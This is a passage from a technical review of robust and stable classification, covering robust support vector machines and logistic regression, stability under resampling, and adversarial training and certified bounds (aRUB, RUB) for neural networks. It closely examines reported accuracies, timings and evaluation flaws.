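Few practitioners would use a support vector machine without regularization, so the comparison with regularized models matters more. Over all 75 data sets, the support vector machine that was robust to uncertainty in both features and labels beat the regularized one 26 times, lost 35 times and tied 14 times. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower on average. For logistic regression, the robust version was almost even with the regularized one, with 32 wins, 33 losses and 10 ties.

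In the introduction, Bertsimas and colleagues put the gain over regularization at 2.1 points for support vector machines and 1.2 points for logistic regression when the rule holds. Their detailed results instead give 0.5 ± 1.1 and 1.9 ± 1.6, neither clearly different from zero. These figures come from only 15 and 13 data sets, apparently because the rule now uses the regularized model's accuracy.

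Bertsimas and colleagues read the results more favorably. They point out that where the rule holds, the robust models did better on a majority of the data sets (8 of 15 and 8 of 13), and they call them competitive elsewhere. They conclude that classifiers benefit from a principled approach to robustness even when the alternative is regularization. The logistic regression results are at least compatible with a modest benefit on difficult data with many features, but it is hard to see a benefit for support vector machines.

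The paper's own two examples of faulty data fit this pattern:

| Data set | Model | Nominal | Robust-in-both | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (features from images) | Support vector machine | 93.5% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Contraception survey (self-reported labels) | Support vector machine | 67.8% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.1% |

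On the tumour data, the robust models clearly outperformed the nominal ones, but regularized models did as well or better. On the survey data, protecting against wrong labels made little difference.

As the theory predicts, the feature-robust support vector machine and the regularized one performed similarly, differing by an average of 0.2 ± 0.4 points over the 75 data sets. Adding label robustness gave disappointing results. Based on the accuracies the paper lists for each data set, the support vector machine robust in both features and labels was about 0.6 points less accurate on average than the feature-robust one, the opposite of the result on the artificial data. This is probably because of the tuning. Many of the data sets are small, and with 80 examples the validation set has only 16, so the wrong model can easily get the highest validation score. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest the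 same explanation for the trees, where feature robustness alone also won more often than both kinds together.

### Solving times

The time needed to train a robust model is also part of its price. Bertsimas and colleagues timed single training runs with ρ = 0.01 and up to 10% of the labels wrong. These are the times in seconds for three of the data sets:

| Data set (examples, features) | Model | Nominal | Feature-robust | Label-robust | Robust-in-both |
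|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes (1,372, 4) | Support vector machine | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.50 | 4.77 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Nursery (12,960, 19) | Support vector machine | 0.05 | 0.36 | 58.58 | 91.70 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.03 | 4.70 | 5.45 |
| CNAE-9 (1,080, 856) | Support vector machine | 0.02 | 0.32 | 2.41 | 15.81 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.41 | 113.24 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

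Feature robustness usually adds little training time, although it slowed logistic regression badly on CNAE-9. Bertsimas and colleagues say that label robustness generally slows training by a factor of 10 to 100. For the support vector machine on the nursery data, the factor was over 1,000, though the linear program without binary variables would probably avoid much of that slowdown. For trees, the solver often failed to prove its answer optimal within the one-hour limit, with or without label robustness. Tuning multiplies these times, because the analyst has to solve the problem once for every combination of ρ and Γ.

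### Stable classification

A classifier can also be fragile when all its data are correct, because training on a slightly different sample of the same population may produce a quite different model. Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022), in *Stable Classification*, give the example of a hospital system that warns of sepsis. If the hospital retrains the system on newer data and the model changes a lot, many patients may trigger alerts even though their condition hasn't changed.

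The usual procedure splits the data at random into a training part and a validation part. The stable method instead looks for the model that does best on the hardest possible training part. If $f_i(m)$ is the loss of model $m$ on example $i$, and the training part has $k$ of the $n$ examples, the problem is

$$\min_m\ \max_z\ \sum_i z_i f_i(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i = k, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\},$$

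where $z_i = 1$ puts example $i$ in the training part. A typical choice is $k = 0.7n$. For any given model, the hardest part consists of the $k$ examples with the largest losses. With losses of 3, 1 and 0.5 and $k = 2$, the total is 4.

Duality works here as it did for the budget Γ, with $k$ in its place:

$$\min_{m,\theta,u}\ k\theta + \sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta + u_i \ge f_i(m), \quad u_i \ge 0.$$

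In the example, θ = 1 and $u = (2, 0, 0)$ give 2·1 + 2 = 4. With the hinge loss, the problem is a linear program. The method does not help against wrong labels, because a mislabeled example tends to have a large loss and so nearly always belongs to the hardest part.

The dual form works for support vector machines and logistic regression. For trees and random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, Bertsimas and colleagues offer two other approaches. One draws 20 training parts at random and minimizes the worst total loss among them. The other, the cutting-plane method, starts with a few training parts, then repeatedly finds the hardest one for the current model and adds it to the problem.

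Bertsimas and his coauthors tested the method on 30 UCI data sets. For each one, they set aside 10% of the examples for testing and trained 100 models on random resamples of the rest. Stability here means that the 100 models assign similar probabilities to the same test example. They measured it by the variance of those probabilities, averaged over the test examples, so lower is better. This time the original support vector machine and logistic regression included regularization.

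| Model | Stable version | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, stable | Variance, original | Variance, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Dual form | 77.3% | 80.7% | 0.0085 | 0.0057 |
| Logistic regression | Dual form | 67.2% | 66.8% | 0.0100 | 0.0093 |
| Random forest | 20 random parts | 84.7% | 84.9% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Decision tree | 20 random parts | 82.8% | 82.5% | 0.029 | 0.026 |

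The support vector machine seems to improve in both respects, and its stable version trained in less than a third of the time. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that practitioners have "little reason not to employ the methodology". But the stable version was more accurate on six data sets, less accurate on seven and equally accurate on 17. Its average gain in accuracy comes from five data sets on which the original scored between 50% and 63%.

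The baseline is probably at fault on at least two of those five data sets. The original support vector machine scored 55.6% on the banknote data and 58.3% on one of two data sets about acute inflammations, whereas regularized support vector machines had scored 98.7% and 100% on the same data in the 2019 experiments. In 2022 the 100 original models gave practically identical outputs on both data sets, and their coefficients hardly varied, which suggests that too strong a penalty had pushed the coefficients almost to zero. Such a model gives every example nearly the same score, so it counts as perfectly stable under the variance measure even though it is useless as a classifier.

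The gain in stability is just as concentrated, coming from two small data sets of heart scans on which the original was right only half the time. Over the other 28, the stable version's average variance was slightly higher (0.0060 against 0.0053). The logistic regression baseline also looks too weak, with 71.5% accuracy on the banknotes compared with about 99% in 2019.

The baselines for trees and forests look sound, and the effects there are small. The stable trees had about 10% less variance, but they were 0.3 points less accurate and took about twice as long to train. For random forests, the cutting-plane method reduced variance from 0.016 to 0.014 but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and took almost nine times as long as ordinary training.

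## From data errors to attacks on neural networks

The worst error within a given radius of a data point is also the change an attacker would choose, so protecting against faulty measurements and against adversarial examples can lead to the same optimization problem. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) note in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that most methods for training classifiers to withstand attacks are based on robust optimization.

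The standard version comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed training a neural network by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho} L\big(y_i,\ z(\theta, x_i + \delta_i)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the network's coefficients, $z$ for its outputs (one score per class) and $L$ for the training loss. The inner maximum is the adversarial loss of example $i$. Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps that raise the loss and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. They then train the network on the altered inputs, which is called adversarial training. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the field, the same work set the usual benchmark. In this benchmark, an attacker may change each pixel value in small colour photographs from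 the CIFAR-10 data set by up to 8/255 of its range.

### An exact solution for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the feature-robust model of 2019 already solves this problem exactly. Its maximum over the whole data set splits into a separate maximum for each example, as in the formula of Madry and colleagues, and each has an exact solution. If the examples instead shared a budget, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, adding up the separate worst cases would overestimate the combined one.

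Feature-robust training of a linear classifier is adversarial training against the worst possible attack within the allowed radius. The fast gradient sign method, an attack by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every feature by ρ in whichever direction raises the loss. Against a linear classifier, no change within the same ℓ∞ radius raises the loss more. The robust counterpart accounts for this attack without generating it, because the term $\rho\|w\|_{q^*}$ already gives its effect on the margin.

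In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas and colleagues were concerned with errors in the training data rather than attacks. They measured accuracy on unaltered test data and never attacked their classifiers, so the 2019 results don't show how well those classifiers would withstand an attack. They also chose the radius by validation accuracy, whereas someone defending against attacks has to set it by what the attacker can do, even if this lowers ordinary accuracy.

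### Wrong labels and poisoned data

Wrong labels correspond to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data instead of the inputs to a finished classifier. If the attacker flips at most Γ labels, the correct labels are among those that the label-robust model allows for, so the classifier's total loss on them cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimized. This guarantee covers only the training examples, and the bound may be too high to be useful when Γ is large.

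Ho-Nguyen and Wright protect against changes in the probability distribution that generates the data. For linear classifiers, their model leads to the ramp loss, which resembles the hinge loss but stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side. This limits how much a mislabeled point can shift the boundary, and in their tests with mislabeled points the ramp loss performed better than the hinge loss. For neural networks, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) developed a training method with certified protection against both poisoning and altered inputs. They report that it requires little more computation than adversarial training.

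### Why neural networks are harder

A typical neural network passes its input through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $a$ and outputs $[a]^+ = \max\{a, 0\}$, called the ReLU function. The last layer adds up the results into a score $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, let $d_k(x) = z_k(x) - z_y(x)$ be the lead of a wrong class $k$ over the correct one. The network withstands an attack if $d_k$ stays negative for every wrong class $k$.

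The worst case is the maximum of $d_k$ over the uncertainty set. For a linear function, the dual norm gives this maximum directly, and robust optimization also has tools for functions that are concave in the uncertain quantities. A network is neither linear nor concave, because the ReLU is convex, multiplying it by a negative weight makes it concave, and a network mixes weights of both signs. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no known method is fast in all cases.

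Bertsimas worked on this problem with Xavier Boix, Kimberly Villalobos Carballo and Dick den Hertog. They replaced the adversarial loss with an easily computed expression that is meant to be at least as large, and minimized that expression in training. *Integrating Optimization and Modern Machine Learning* (2024), Villalobos Carballo's doctoral thesis, which Bertsimas supervised, describes the two resulting methods, aRUB (approximated robust upper bound) and RUB (robust upper bound).

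### aRUB, a linear approximation

The first method treats each lead as if it were linear near the input. Its gradient $\nabla_x d_k$ lists how fast the lead rises with each feature, and the dual norm gives the most that a perturbation could add. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for networks, the method minimizes

$$\log \sum_k \exp\big(d_k(x) + \rho\,\|\nabla_x d_k(x)\|_{q^*}\big)$$

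averaged over the training examples. With two classes and no hidden layers, this is exactly the feature-robust logistic regression of 2019.

For a real network, the formula differs from the adversarial loss in two ways. First, it gives each wrong class its own worst perturbation, although an attacker has to choose a single one, and this can only make the result too high. Second, it uses a linear approximation of the network, which can make the result too high or too low. The approximation is exact as long as the perturbation does not switch any unit on or off, so it works best for small radii.

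Villalobos Carballo compared the formula with the loss under PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, across all the networks trained on 46 UCI data sets. The formula's value was higher than the loss in 99% of the checks at a radius of 0.01, 95% at 0.1 and 79% at 1. The true shares may be lower, because PGD does not always find the worst perturbation. The method therefore does not prove anything about any particular input.

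The linear approximation can fail on a network with one feature and two hidden units. Suppose the lead of the wrong class is $d(x) = 6[x]^+ - [x+1]^+$, the input is $x = -0.2$ and the radius is 0.6. The lead is −0.8, so the network classifies the input correctly. Only the second unit is active, and the slope is −1. The linear approximation therefore puts the worst lead at −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, which implies that no perturbation within the radius changes the classification. But raising $x$ to 0.4 activates the first unit and makes the lead 2.4 − 1.4 = 1, so the network misclassifies the input.

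### RUB, a proved bound

RUB splits the lead into a convex part, from the units with positive weights, and a concave part, from those with negative weights. It keeps the convex part and replaces each $[a]^+$ in the concave part with $ta$, where $t$ is 1 if the unit is active on the original input and 0 otherwise. Since $ta$ is never larger than $[a]^+$ and is subtracted, the replacement never lowers the lead.

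In the example, the lead becomes $6[x]^+ - (x+1)$, which is convex. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region, so checking $x = -0.8$ and $x = 0.4$ is enough. The lead is −0.2 at the first point and 1 at the second, so the bound is 1, which here equals the exact worst case. In general the bound is higher than the true worst case, especially when a perturbation switches off units in the concave part.

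With many features, the method needs a region with few corners. The ℓ1 region limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features to ρ, and at each corner a single feature increases or decreases by ρ. For an image with 784 pixels, this region has 1,568 corners. The ℓ∞ region has $2^{784}$, so RUB's guarantee covers only ℓ1 attacks. For networks with more layers, the method repeats the split from the last layer back to the first.

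Villalobos Carballo derives the bound with conjugate functions, which extend the duality used for the budget Γ to nonlinear problems. The value $t$ is a dual variable, and any choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, though fixing it in advance can make the bound looser.

Earlier methods bound one layer at a time. The best-known example, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017), computes the range of values each unit can take, replaces the ReLU with linear constraints that hold over that range, and uses the result to bound the next layer. The dual of the resulting linear program is a kind of network, so computing the guarantee takes only a few extra passes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a network with a provable test error below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1. Later work lowered this to 3.1%.

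Villalobos Carballo objects that the slack in each layer's bounds carries over to the next. One method that uses such bounds assumes that all the earlier bounds can be attained at the same time, much like Soyster's assumption about the coefficients of a constraint. RUB needs no intermediate bounds, but replacing a ReLU with a straight line is also a relaxation. Villalobos Carballo leaves open how the tightness of the bound changes from layer to layer.

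### Tests against attacks

The experiments covered the 46 UCI data sets and three collections of images: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR. In the main tests, every network had three hidden layers of 200 units. Including all the settings tried, Villalobos Carballo and the others trained more than 40,000 networks. For each type and size of attack, they chose the settings that did best under that attack on validation data. They then attacked the chosen networks with PGD and fast gradient methods and reported the lower of the two accuracies. These are the results for Fashion MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks, in percent:

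| Training | No attack | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 88.1 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 87.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 31.2 | 18.5 |
| Wong and Kolter | 89.2 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| aRUB (ℓ∞) | 89.8 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 52.8 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| RUB | 89.4 | 86.5 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 37.8 |

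At small radii, aRUB nearly matches PGD training and is much faster. On the image data, it processed about 56 batches per second, against 3.7 for PGD training and 473 for nominal training. RUB does much worse than PGD training at a radius of 0.3 but much better at 1. Similarly, on the UCI data sets, aRUB and PGD training ranked best below a radius of about 0.1, and RUB ranked best at large radii. Villalobos Carballo concludes that RUB is "substantially more robust" than the leading methods for larger perturbations.

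### The results at large radii

The figures for the largest radii cannot be true worst-case accuracies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey. A classifier can give that grey picture only one label, which would be right for 10% of the pictures because Fashion MNIST has ten equally common classes. So no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 10% at a radius of 0.5 or more.

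The experiments used either this scaling or standardized pixels, whichever gave better robustness. Standardizing divides the values by their standard deviation, about 0.35 for Fashion MNIST, which stretches their range to about 2.8. An attack with a radius of about 1.4 can then turn any image into the uniform grey. A radius of 5 is more than enough under either scaling, so neither RUB's 37.8% nor PGD training's 18.5% can be a true worst case.

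The 55.8% at a radius of 1 is impossible if pixels range from 0 to 1, but this argument does not rule it out if pixels are standardized. However, a radius of 1 in standardized units is only about a third of the pixel range, so the attack would have been much weaker than one of the same radius on pixels from 0 to 1.

The attacks therefore missed adversarial examples that must exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, recommends checking that larger perturbations always make attacks more successful and that very large ones reduce accuracy to random guessing. RUB's accuracy hardly changes between radii of 0.3 and 1. The selection of networks may have made this worse, because picking the network that does best under a particular attack favours networks on which that attack happens to fail, even if another would succeed.

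A stronger attack can change such results substantially. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), a network trained for a radius of 0.5 was right 80% of the time under the PGD attack used in training, but only 30% of the time under a stronger one. RUB may likewise lead at large radii only because its networks are harder to attack with these particular methods.

These radii are also far above the usual range. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) counts 12/255 and 16/255 as large, or about 0.05 and 0.06 of the pixel range. At a radius of 0.1 on Fashion MNIST, PGD training beats RUB by 15 points.

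### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy does not have this problem, because it does not depend on the strength of any attack. If RUB's bound on the lead is negative for every wrong class, no ℓ1 perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. The share of test images for which this holds and the prediction is right is a lower limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Villalobos Carballo applied the same bound to networks trained in other ways, with these results for Fashion MNIST:

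| Training | ρ = 2.8 | ρ = 8.4 | ρ = 14 | ρ = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 77.5% | 41.0% | 15.0% | 9.9% |
| PGD | 78.8% | 40.4% | 19.2% | 15.6% |
| aRUB (ℓ1) | 85.6% | 74.0% | 69.6% | 47.5% |
| RUB | 86.0% | 80.6% | 76.2% | 67.0% |

RUB gives a real guarantee, but the smallest ℓ1 radius in the table, 2.8, is a mild test. A change of that size cannot turn three pixels from black to white, and even the nominal network has a certified accuracy of 77.5% at this radius. The results at a radius of 28 are more impressive.

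PGD-trained networks may be more robust than their low certified accuracy indicates. At a radius of 28, the ℓ1 attacks left 73.2% of predictions correct for PGD training and 75.7% for RUB. The true accuracy of a PGD-trained network could be anywhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the bound is probably loose for networks that were not trained to reduce it. A fairer test would compare RUB with another method that certifies ℓ1 robustness, but the experiments did not include one.

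The guarantee does not carry over well to ℓ∞ attacks either. With 784 pixels, an ℓ1 radius of 28 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 28/784, or about 0.036. RUB's certified accuracy on MNIST at that radius is 75.0%, whereas Wong and Kolter guaranteed more than 94.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. But their guarantee covers ℓ1 changes only up to 0.1, while RUB certifies 97.1% of the MNIST images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.8. Which guarantee is more useful depends on whether the attacker changes a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly.

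The same figures suggest that the comparison in the RUB experiments put Wong and Kolter's method at a disadvantage. Their original convolutional network, a type designed for images, provably reached 94.2% accuracy on MNIST. The simpler network trained with their method in the RUB experiments reached 90.8% under attacks of the same nominal radius.

### Memory and the CIFAR results

Checking two points for every input feature takes a lot of memory. On the UCI data sets, which have few features, RUB processed 65 batches per second, against 4.5 for PGD training. On images, RUB's rate fell to 4.8. Villalobos Carballo shows how to extend the bound to convolutional networks but did not test the extension because of the memory it would need.

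The CIFAR results are weak for every method. RUB classified about 50% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 21.6% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1. At radius 0.3 it was no better than guessing. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 5.54 was 45.7%, against 37.2% for the nominal network. Much of the problem is the type of network, since a nominal convolutional network classified 71.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

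The finding that robust training improves accuracy on unaltered data also depends on the type of network. On CIFAR, PGD training raised this accuracy from 46.7% to 54.1% in the simple network. In the convolutional network, aRUB raised it only from 71.3% to 72.0%, and PGD training lowered it to 70.8%. The large gain in the simple network probably comes from regularizing a network that overfits, much as with the unregularized support vector machines of 2019. Robust training also has an extra parameter to tune, the radius, which gives more chances to find a good network.

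### Later work and current standards

In *Holistic Deep Learning* (2021), Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues built on aRUB rather than RUB because they wanted a method that adds little training time. They combined its gradient term with the worst-case training part from *Stable Classification* and a penalty that sets many of the network's coefficients to zero. In tests on 45 UCI data sets and the same three image collections, pursuing one aim often helped with another. For example, adding stability and the penalty made networks more robust, and combining robustness with stability improved ordinary accuracy. They acknowledge that aRUB is not always an upper bound and suggest that other methods may suit large uncertainty sets better.

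Attack methods have also become more standardized. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. One of them, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so it can succeed where misleading gradients defeat PGD. *Auto-ART* recounts that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, the original accuracy figures were often over ten percentage points too high. The RUB experiments used only gradient-based attacks.

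According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, as of September 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 CIFAR-10 models from that benchmark, published between 2018 and 2024, with standard models of the same architecture to measure how much ordinary accuracy the robust models lose. This loss is a version of the price of robustness.

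Choosing the uncertainty set is as much of a problem for neural networks as for linear programming. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose any attack at any strength, worst-case accuracy fell below that of random guessing.
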